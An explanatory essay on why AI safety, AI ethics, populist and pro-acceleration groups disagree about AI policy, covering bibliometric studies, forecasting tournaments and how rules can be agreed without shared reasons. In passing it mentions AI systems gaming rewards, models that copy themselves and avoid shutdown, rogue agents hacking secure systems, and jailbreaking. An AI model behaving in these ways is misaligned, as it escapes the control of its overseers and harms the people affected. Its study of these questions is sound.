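# Agreement on AI policy between groups that disagree about timelines and values

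## Which groups disagree about AI policy, and over what?

AI policy consists of the laws, technical standards and company commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The researchers, campaigners, companies and politicians who try to shape it disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive, which harms matter most and what a good society looks like. Some of them still support the same rules. They can do so without settling their differences, because people can vote for a rule or sign on to it for different reasons.

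Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a joint transparency plan in October 2024, although they still disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the month before. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented policy institute. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and was running the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, published in TIME as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an AI company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in one of its models. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its "safety case", the argument for why a model will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the safety case. The law would protect employees who report dangers,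 with wording taken from SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo argued that a public that does not know what the companies are building might pass "clueless laws" that do harm, or might do nothing when action was merited. Opponents of SB 1047 have more reason to fear bad laws and supporters have more reason to fear inaction, but both need the same information. Ball later joined the White House science office, according to a note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025). Kokotajlo became known for AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that he described to Lawfare as his team's best guess at each step. The team's *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes openness part of a proposed safety deal between the United States and China, a much larger project than anything Ball agreed to in 2024.

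### The groups

The AI safety community is concerned mainly with loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from advanced AI. Its members often have in mind strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would match the best humans at virtually all cognitive work and at learning, adapting and acting on its own. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if such a system pursued goals that people had not intended. Alignment is the attempt to prevent this. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated the concern as engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward without doing the task, and how people can supervise work too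 large for them to check.

Much of the AI safety community's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was at first very sceptical, but that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the century's most pressing existential threat. Safety advocates also disagree among themselves. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity (Kaste, 2025). Others work at Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable models, and hope to make the technology safe from within the industry.

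The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with discrimination, labour, accountability and power in AI systems already in use. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Suppose a hiring program turns away qualified women. On Roytburg and Miller's account, a safety researcher will tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will look at the history of unequal hiring that the program has learned and now repeats on a larger scale. Ethics researchers want affected people to take part in design and institutions that can hold someone responsible. Many also make the distraction argument, the claim that attention to future catastrophe draws money and concern away from harms AI does now. Engineers, in turn, complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model.

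A third group rejects the premise of superintelligence but still considers AI important. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but slowly and under human control. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because firms and institutions adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories invent them.

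In *AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive US organisation, writes that left-wing AI Populists define themselves by their answer to "who has power?", while every other faction defines itself by its answer to "what is AI?" She says most people are open to the technology itself but object to the wealth, corruption and climate damage that come with its present course. Right-wing populists in Donald Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement share some of that suspicion. Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* describes a wing around Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, that fears unelected corporate elites, a weaker nation and an unstable society.

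How far this wing speaks for Trump's voters is disputed. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that the group Humans First presents itself as the voice of the MAGA base, while sources familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. The conservative coalition also includes strong supporters of AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* contrasts Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, with a base that distrusts Silicon Valley over both immigration and AI.

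Those who want faster development include investors, company founders and self-described accelerationists. They expect AI to bring abundance, and some say delay would prolong suffering that it could relieve. In American politics, they argue that regulation protects large incumbents and helps China. They also want preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter.

### Facts, values and means

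The groups argue about facts, values and what policy can achieve, often all at once. Separating these disputes is useful because evidence may narrow a dispute about facts but will do much less to narrow one about justice.

The most familiar factual dispute is over AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will reach a stated level, usually given as a median year or a probability by a date. Kokotajlo's scenario had AI transforming the world within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades. The difficulty of alignment is a separate question, and people with the same timeline can disagree about it. Soares thinks nobody knows how to keep a superhuman system under control, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough.

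Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that disagreement over the probability of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the roots of the division between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. People in the safety community generally think that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that no one can control, while people in the ethics community think this is negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. This leads them to disagree about how urgent the problem is, how money should be spent, which regulations are proportionate, and even whether people who warn of rogue AI are speaking in good faith.

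People who agree on forecasts can still disagree about priorities because their values differ. Two people might agree on the chance of a catastrophe in 2060 but disagree about how much to spend on it today, because one thinks we owe more to people now alive than to people not yet born. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give this example in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, and add that someone who puts the worst off in society first will probably work on fairness, whatever they think about speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues find the same pattern across research communities, with safety research mostly expressing a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics research mostly expressing a concern for those who carry the heaviest burdens.

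Liberty is another such value. In September 2025 Melania Trump praised AI at the White House alongside technology executives. Less than a mile away, the Republican senator Josh Hawley told a conservative audience that AI "threatens the common man's liberty" (Miller, 2025, *AI vs. MAGA*). Concern for liberty can also unite people who agree on little else. According to Axios, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground on surveillance with libertarian lawmakers on the right. Religious convictions work in a similar way. A believer who holds that only a person may judge another person has a reason to refuse an automated court, however accurate it is.

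Values can also clash within a single camp. In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht lists the American right's instincts on AI as small government, scepticism of technology companies, protection of American jobs and strategic supremacy. A conservative who wants to restrain the companies may need a larger government to do it.

People who share both a forecast and a goal may still disagree about what policy can do and whom to trust to carry it out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI models through voluntary steps that might later become legally binding. The British campaigner Chris Rose agreed with the aim, "only not on his terms". In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, Rose (2026) wanted governments to halt the construction of data centres, arguing that a halt would give the public time and control that a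 company's promise would not.

Other disagreements concern what to do about AI's dangers. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody can work on productively because nobody has set foot on the planet. Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as a claim about what research can accomplish now, which could hold even if the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be normal technology. They recommend resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb many kinds of shocks. Child safety advocates agree that companies should answer for harm to children but disagree about remedies. Gage notes that Fairplay and Encode want companies to verify users' ages, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,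 rejects as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

The debate over China combines disagreements about facts, values and what policy can achieve. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts a narrative in which all countries face a common danger and should slow down together with one in which the United States is racing an adversary and must speed up alone. People can disagree about whether such a race exists, which is partly a factual question; about how much risk a country should accept to win it, which is a question of value; and about whether Beijing would keep an agreement, which affects what policy can achieve. The two narratives lead to opposite policies, yet the project observes that many of the leading players want to believe both.

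### How "near-term" and "long-term" came to stand for all this

For years researchers described the field in simpler terms. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported a split between experts who wanted action on superintelligence, even if it was decades or centuries away, and experts who dismissed the fear as premature and preferred to work on AI that existed or soon would. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the first group "futurists" and the second "presentists".

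Baum thought the dispute was a poor use of attention and suggested distinguishing instead between "intellectualists", who build AI because it is intellectually interesting, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Societalists could work together, whether they focus on the near or the long term, to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, support safer technical designs, and back policies that help in both periods. This distinction would be hard to use today because investors who want fewer rules also promise great benefits to society, so nearly every group in the debate would claim to be societalist.

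In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities, one focused on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias and the other on less certain ones such as superhuman AI. They kept the terms "near-term" and "long-term" but called the perceived disconnect a mistake, because the issues have many connections.

Prunkl and Whittlestone made the more damaging criticism, that the labels do not have a stable meaning. They found that a single author could define "near-term" by date, as the issues society is grappling with today, and "long-term" by technology, as the issues that arise when AI is much more advanced. They separated four dimensions that the two labels had run together:

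- Capabilities: does the research concern present AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: does it concern well-understood problems or speculative ones?
- Extremity: does it concern effects of every size or especially large ones?

Each of these is a spectrum, and a person can be at different points on each. A study of how today's algorithms might lock in inequality for generations concerns both present capabilities and long-term impacts, so neither label fits it. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such questions for that reason. They placed most of their own work in roughly this area.

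The labels also led people to answer arguments their opponents had not made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom by using a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not close. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on its being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger now.

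The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are not neutral either. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can suggest that people who study discrimination are short-sighted, although discrimination will not disappear soon. "Long-term" is flattering to those who claim it, and it may also be inaccurate, since failures of control could do serious harm within a decade. Events have borne out that last point, as the news Rose was responding to when he made his case in September 2026 already included reports of rogue AI agents hacking secure systems.

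### Six factions and the word "safety"

The academic papers mostly describe researchers. The four dimensions sort researchers' priorities well but leave out the populists' question of who should control the technology. Gage's guide includes that question because it maps politics. The November 2026 edition, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), names six groups in the United States: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Only AI Safety and AI Ethics correspond to the two communities in the older literature. The Tech Right makes the case for speed and preemption described above. Pragmatists, in her account, shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. None of the six matches the normal technology view.

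The guide was produced by the Higher Ground Institute, a political organisation. The institute says its purpose is to help progressive groups use new technology, and Higher Ground Labs announced its launch in an email that mentioned propelling Democratic groups forward. Gage is close to progressive politics, so she is probably a good source on the left-wing populists, whom she calls the accountability wing of the progressive movement, but her descriptions of opponents call for more caution.

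Other maps look quite different, and the number of factions they show depends a good deal on whose statements they include. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted about 740 social media accounts into five clusters using AI-written summaries of their posts. The clusters included "Open Source Democratizers" and "Paradigm Skeptics", but there was no populist cluster of the left or the right.

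According to Gage's guide, the factions mean different things by "safety". The AI Safety faction means protection from extinction, AI Ethics means freedom from bias and discrimination, and MAGA Populists mean the protection of children. The Tech Right sees the word as a disguise for regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep out competitors. The term's meaning has also changed over time. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, an earlier guide to the factions, recalled that "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the phrase to "election integrity", a cause that everyone claims to support and each side defines for itself.

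Some philosophers would settle the dispute by widening the term "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with work on catastrophe and should also count as AI safety. Bristow and colleagues argue that the definition matters to the people affected, because if "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem, even for the person it sends the police to arrest. A wider definition would avoid slighting that person, but legislatures would still have to decide which danger to deal with first.

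Groups also use other shared terms to mean different things. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz uses "democratize AI" to mean releasing models openly with little regulation, while the AI Populists use it to mean public ownership and access. "Accountability" means tests of AI models to the AI Safety faction, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to the AI Populists. A coalition that campaigned for accountability could therefore win its vote and only then discover that its members disagreed about whether to set up a testing laboratory or break up the companies.

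## How separate are the groups, and does discussion bring them closer?

Researchers are the easiest of these groups to study, because they leave a record of what they wrote and with whom. Two teams have used that record to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. Populists, investors and campaigners leave no comparable record, so the measurements do not cover them. In 2023, forecasting researchers tested whether discussion brings people closer by paying people who disagreed about AI to debate it for two months.

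### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched for 114 keywords from safety research and 102 from ethics research, then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed if not. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

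Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of co-author links that join two safety specialists or two ethics specialists. Among authors with more than one paper, it was 83.1%. It would have been about 50% if they had chosen co-authors at random, since the two groups are of similar size. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see how much the links between the fields depended on them. Homophily rose to 85.8% without the top 100 authors and to 90.7% without the top 400.

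They concluded that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics specialists. (The abstract credits 5% of papers with more than 85% of the connections, but the results count authors.) When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, and very little comes from the split between safety and ethics.

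The distances between safety and ethics researchers are also modest. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

The 83.1% figure seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of those with at least two papers. Homophily was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and these combine to give 83.1% only if the calculation used just those two categories. If so, the 83.1% describes only specialists, who were a minority.

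The keywords are too loose to show that half of these researchers work in both fields. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, which also includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". A fairness researcher who mentioned validating a method could have been counted as a mixed author without doing any work on AI safety. The study provides good evidence that specialists rarely write together, but much weaker evidence about how many people are specialists.

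### How the two fields write about each other

People can read and answer each other's work without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this kind of contact in 3,555 papers. They took 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The safety papers included preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, because safety researchers publish much of their work that way.

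Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. Integration measured how far it brought the concerns of both fields into one framework. They treated a score of 3 or 4 as high, and called the four combinations of high and low scores modes of engagement. They left out 19 papers because they could not obtain the full text.

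| Mode | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field's positions nor combines the two sets of concerns | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Puts both sets of concerns side by side without discussing the other field's positions | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the differences and connects the two fields' concerns | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
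| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's framing | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some argued that fears of losing control assume AI works much better than deployed systems do, and others made the distraction argument. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field (40% did, compared with 25% of ethics papers), but usually in passing. This does not show that safety researchers are more open-minded, since mentioning fairness in an introduction takes little effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can use the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own work.

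GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had classed as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly measure how persuasive those reasons were. Because they checked only 100 of more than 3,300 disengaged papers, the model may have missed many papers that belonged in the rare modes.

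The 95.4% disengagement figure, which people are most likely to quote, is hard to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they cannot tell from their scores whether anyone refused. A paper about making a robot cope with noisy sensors scores low on both scales because of its topic. The study also has no comparison with other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as cancer biology and public health, so we cannot tell whether 95.4% is high. If 95% of papers in those fields also scored as disengaged, the divide in AI would look like an ordinary division of labour. The differences between the ethics and safety papers do not have this problem, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored both groups by the same method.

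The 163 papers in the three rare modes contain less outright disagreement than one would expect from the public quarrel. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified 94 recurring topics in them and recorded each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discussed. Of the 1,254 stances, 70.89% were endorsements, 26.32% accepted the risk or remedy under certain conditions, and 1.36% (about 17) contested it. The rest were neutral descriptions.

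That 1.36% probably understates the conflict. No human coded these papers independently, and people mostly write about risks they take seriously. One topic was "critical examination of AI concepts and narratives", so a paper that attacked the other field's assumptions could count as endorsing that topic. Even so, conditional acceptance was about nineteen times as common as rejection, which suggests that many published arguments are about when a remedy works and for whom.

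### The problems both fields work on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use, undisclosed training data and weak governance. But the two fields often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers ask whether someone turned down by an automated system gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers look inside the model for ways to monitor and control it. On governance, ethics researchers want to establish who is liable for harm, while safety researchers care more about whether the system is technically reliable.

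The fields cooperate most on values, but they also fight over them. About 31% of the critical bridging papers dealt with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper examines a safety technique, such as training a model on human judgements of its answers, and discusses whose judgements should be used. Confrontational papers also discuss values, but raise doubts about whether contested values can be combined into a single target for a model.

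The two fields hardly engage with each other on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers dealt with protecting models against adversarial attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This gap matters because one field's safeguard can undo the other's. For example, some methods for reducing toxic language bias a model against marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark for such conflicts, which would test whether a model both resists jailbreaking (attempts to trick it into breaking its rules) and treats groups fairly.

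Ethics and safety researchers both distrust tests of AI, and this may be their most useful overlap for policy. About three quarters of each field's papers, among the 163, discussed what evaluations of AI can establish. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks do not define what they claim to measure. Safety researchers have found that probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may instead detect something as trivial as the word "not". In these papers, both groups also largely agree that competition between developers undermines precautions, but they differ over whether anyone could enforce cooperation.

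People can share a concern, such as public oversight, without working on it together. Oversight came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side but in only one of the 21 from the ethics side, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ethics researchers who care about oversight tend to write about AI safety as critics.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

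Neither study had people who disagree talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice, bringing together specialists in various dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. AI ethics researchers were not one of the groups.

In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers blamed the format, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the case that AI could cause extinction before, and had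 to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view.

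The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The conversations caused little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously since GPT-4 came out.

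Misunderstanding does not explain the result very well. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics said many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group said that alignment is an unsolved problem, that progress is fast and that competition makes developers careless.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents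 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The best cruxes mostly differed between the two sides, with the concerned group's about alignment research and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

Part of the difficulty is that a consistent sceptic expects to remain sceptical. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore consistently expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1% to the average.

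The two sides disagreed less about the long run. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance of disaster over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

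Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap to four disputed questions:

- How long will it take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will killing everyone remain difficult even for a very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The two groups' disagreements on these questions reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

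This was a small study without a comparison group, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. People with less extreme views might have moved more. But experts in other fields do not often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

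The groups can also be far apart in their estimates but closer on policy. The sceptics gave a median chance of 1% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the other group gave 32%. But one sceptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance of such an event and a 25% chance.

### What forecasters have come to expect since

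By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. AI had advanced faster than both groups expected. This counts against the superforecasters' forecasts on timelines more than those on extinction, which none of the 38 questions could settle. One of the questions due to be answered in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

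In 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that, despite conflicting narratives about AI, almost no one had systematically documented what these groups believe and why.

Since then, experts and superforecasters have drawn closer on how capable and important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year, in which AGI meant a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. This is a lower bar than strong AGI. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in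 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved in nine months. Events seem to have done more to bring the groups together than eight weeks of calls did in 2023, although it is easier to agree that a technology matters than that it might kill everyone.

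The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a second survey, which closed in June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put the chance at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and members of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

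Experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. They gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The institute's summary gives these figures only for experts, so the old gap with the superforecasters may well remain.

The panel's numbers need careful reading because one early question asked members to predict how the panel would vote at the end of 2030, rather than how likely they thought an outcome was. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its account of the result after readers objected. The AGI question also depends on a future vote of the panel. People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about what follows. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration*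 (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, started from the problem that people disagree about what the same measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply.

Disagreement about AI's capabilities therefore looks fairly tractable, because new systems keep providing evidence and forecasters respond to it. The dispute over extinction is much harder to resolve. The best question that 22 people could find in two months would close about a twentieth of the gap, and the evidence that would close the rest may not exist until it is too late to act on it. It is less clear how hard it would be to narrow the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, because the two fields have mostly worked apart and the forecasting experiments tested a different disagreement. Legislatures will decide many of the rules on AI before any of these disagreements is resolved, so people who want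 common rules will probably have to write them with opponents who still think they are wrong.

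## How can people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons?

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents to a public office within fifteen days. Many people in the AI ethics community support it because they want companies to answer to the people their systems harm. When a program wrongly stops a family's disability payments, the family may have no way to find out what went wrong or whether other families have the same problem. A public record would help them get an explanation, and perhaps compensation. Many people in the AI safety community support the bill because they want early warning of loss of control. They expect AI systems to disobey their operators in small ways before any system does so disastrously, and they want someone outside the company to hear about the small incidents.

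The two groups can back this bill without resolving their other disagreements. Lawyers and philosophers studied such agreements long before AI regulation, mostly in connection with courts, constitutions and religious toleration. Their work helps explain why such agreements are possible and where this one is likely to fail.

### Judges who agree on the result

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) explained how judges with very different beliefs decide cases together. In his account, they agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation of it. They can leave their fundamental principles in dispute because they explain the decision no more abstractly than the case requires.

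Three judges could agree that a city was wrong to refuse a permit for a protest march, even if they disagree about why free speech matters. One thinks people have a right to express themselves, another thinks voters need to hear criticism of the government, and the third doubts that officials will be fair when they choose who may march. They could argue about this for years, but all three can see that the city let another group use the same streets a month earlier and had no more reason to refuse this one. They write that in their judgment and leave out their views on why free speech matters.

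These judges do share a shallow reason, and so do the supporters of the reporting bill. Whether they worry more about discrimination or extinction, the supporters believe that AI companies know about failures that outsiders do not, and that a company often has a motive to keep quiet. This is enough to justify a duty to report, and neither group has to say which danger is greater.

Judges have practical reasons to work this way. A court has to decide the dispute in front of it, often with several judges who did not choose one another and have many other cases waiting. It also has to respect earlier decisions, which other judges reached for a mixture of reasons, so a single theory is unlikely to fit them all. And a judge who writes an ambitious theory into a ruling may commit later courts to results nobody has considered. Sunstein also sees moral value in the practice, which he considers an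 important source of social stability and a way for diverse people to show each other respect. In the march case, the court tells the losing officials that they treated two groups unequally, without telling them that their whole view of politics is wrong.

The judges Sunstein describes move to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction. People's instinct is often to do the opposite and retreat from disputed details to principles that everyone can accept. If supporters of the reporting bill cannot agree on a definition of "harm", his approach suggests listing events instead, such as a death, a wrongful arrest or a power cut. Each group can then check the list against its own concerns.

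Sunstein's Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, suggest that these agreements matter well beyond the courts, including in democratic discussion. The first lecture begins with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who thought people could often agree on "secondary ends" even when they "differ in their ultimate standard". Legislators, however, write rules for events that have not happened yet, while judges usually know what happened and who was involved. Legislators can also decline to act, which judges with a case in front of them generally cannot. An agreement to pass the reporting bill is therefore less secure than an agreement to decide one case. Its supporters agreed about the incidents they thought of, but they may disagree about the next one.

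### Agreement on a principle but not on cases

People can also make an incompletely specified agreement, in which they accept an abstraction but disagree about what it requires. An example is a coalition that campaigns for "accountability" without deciding what the word means. Sunstein (2007) says in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech and equality under the law, is crucial to making a constitution. The people who write it can adopt a phrase together and leave later generations to decide what it covers. Agreement on particular doctrines and practices becomes crucial once people have to live under the constitution.

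The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, left out the justification of the rights and much of their detail. The Catholic Herald recounts the best-known story about it, which the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told in *Man and the State* (1951). People with strongly opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights, and explained that "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why". Maritain added that the dispute begins with the "why". He thought that people could agree on how to act without sharing a theory. According to Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, he believed that nations without a common spirit could still unite around practical principles, provided they all accepted the democratic charter of the United Nations.

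Maritain had some grounds for optimism. In 1947 and 1948 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked thinkers around the world for their views on human rights, and published many of the answers in 1949. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, wrote that they reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches".

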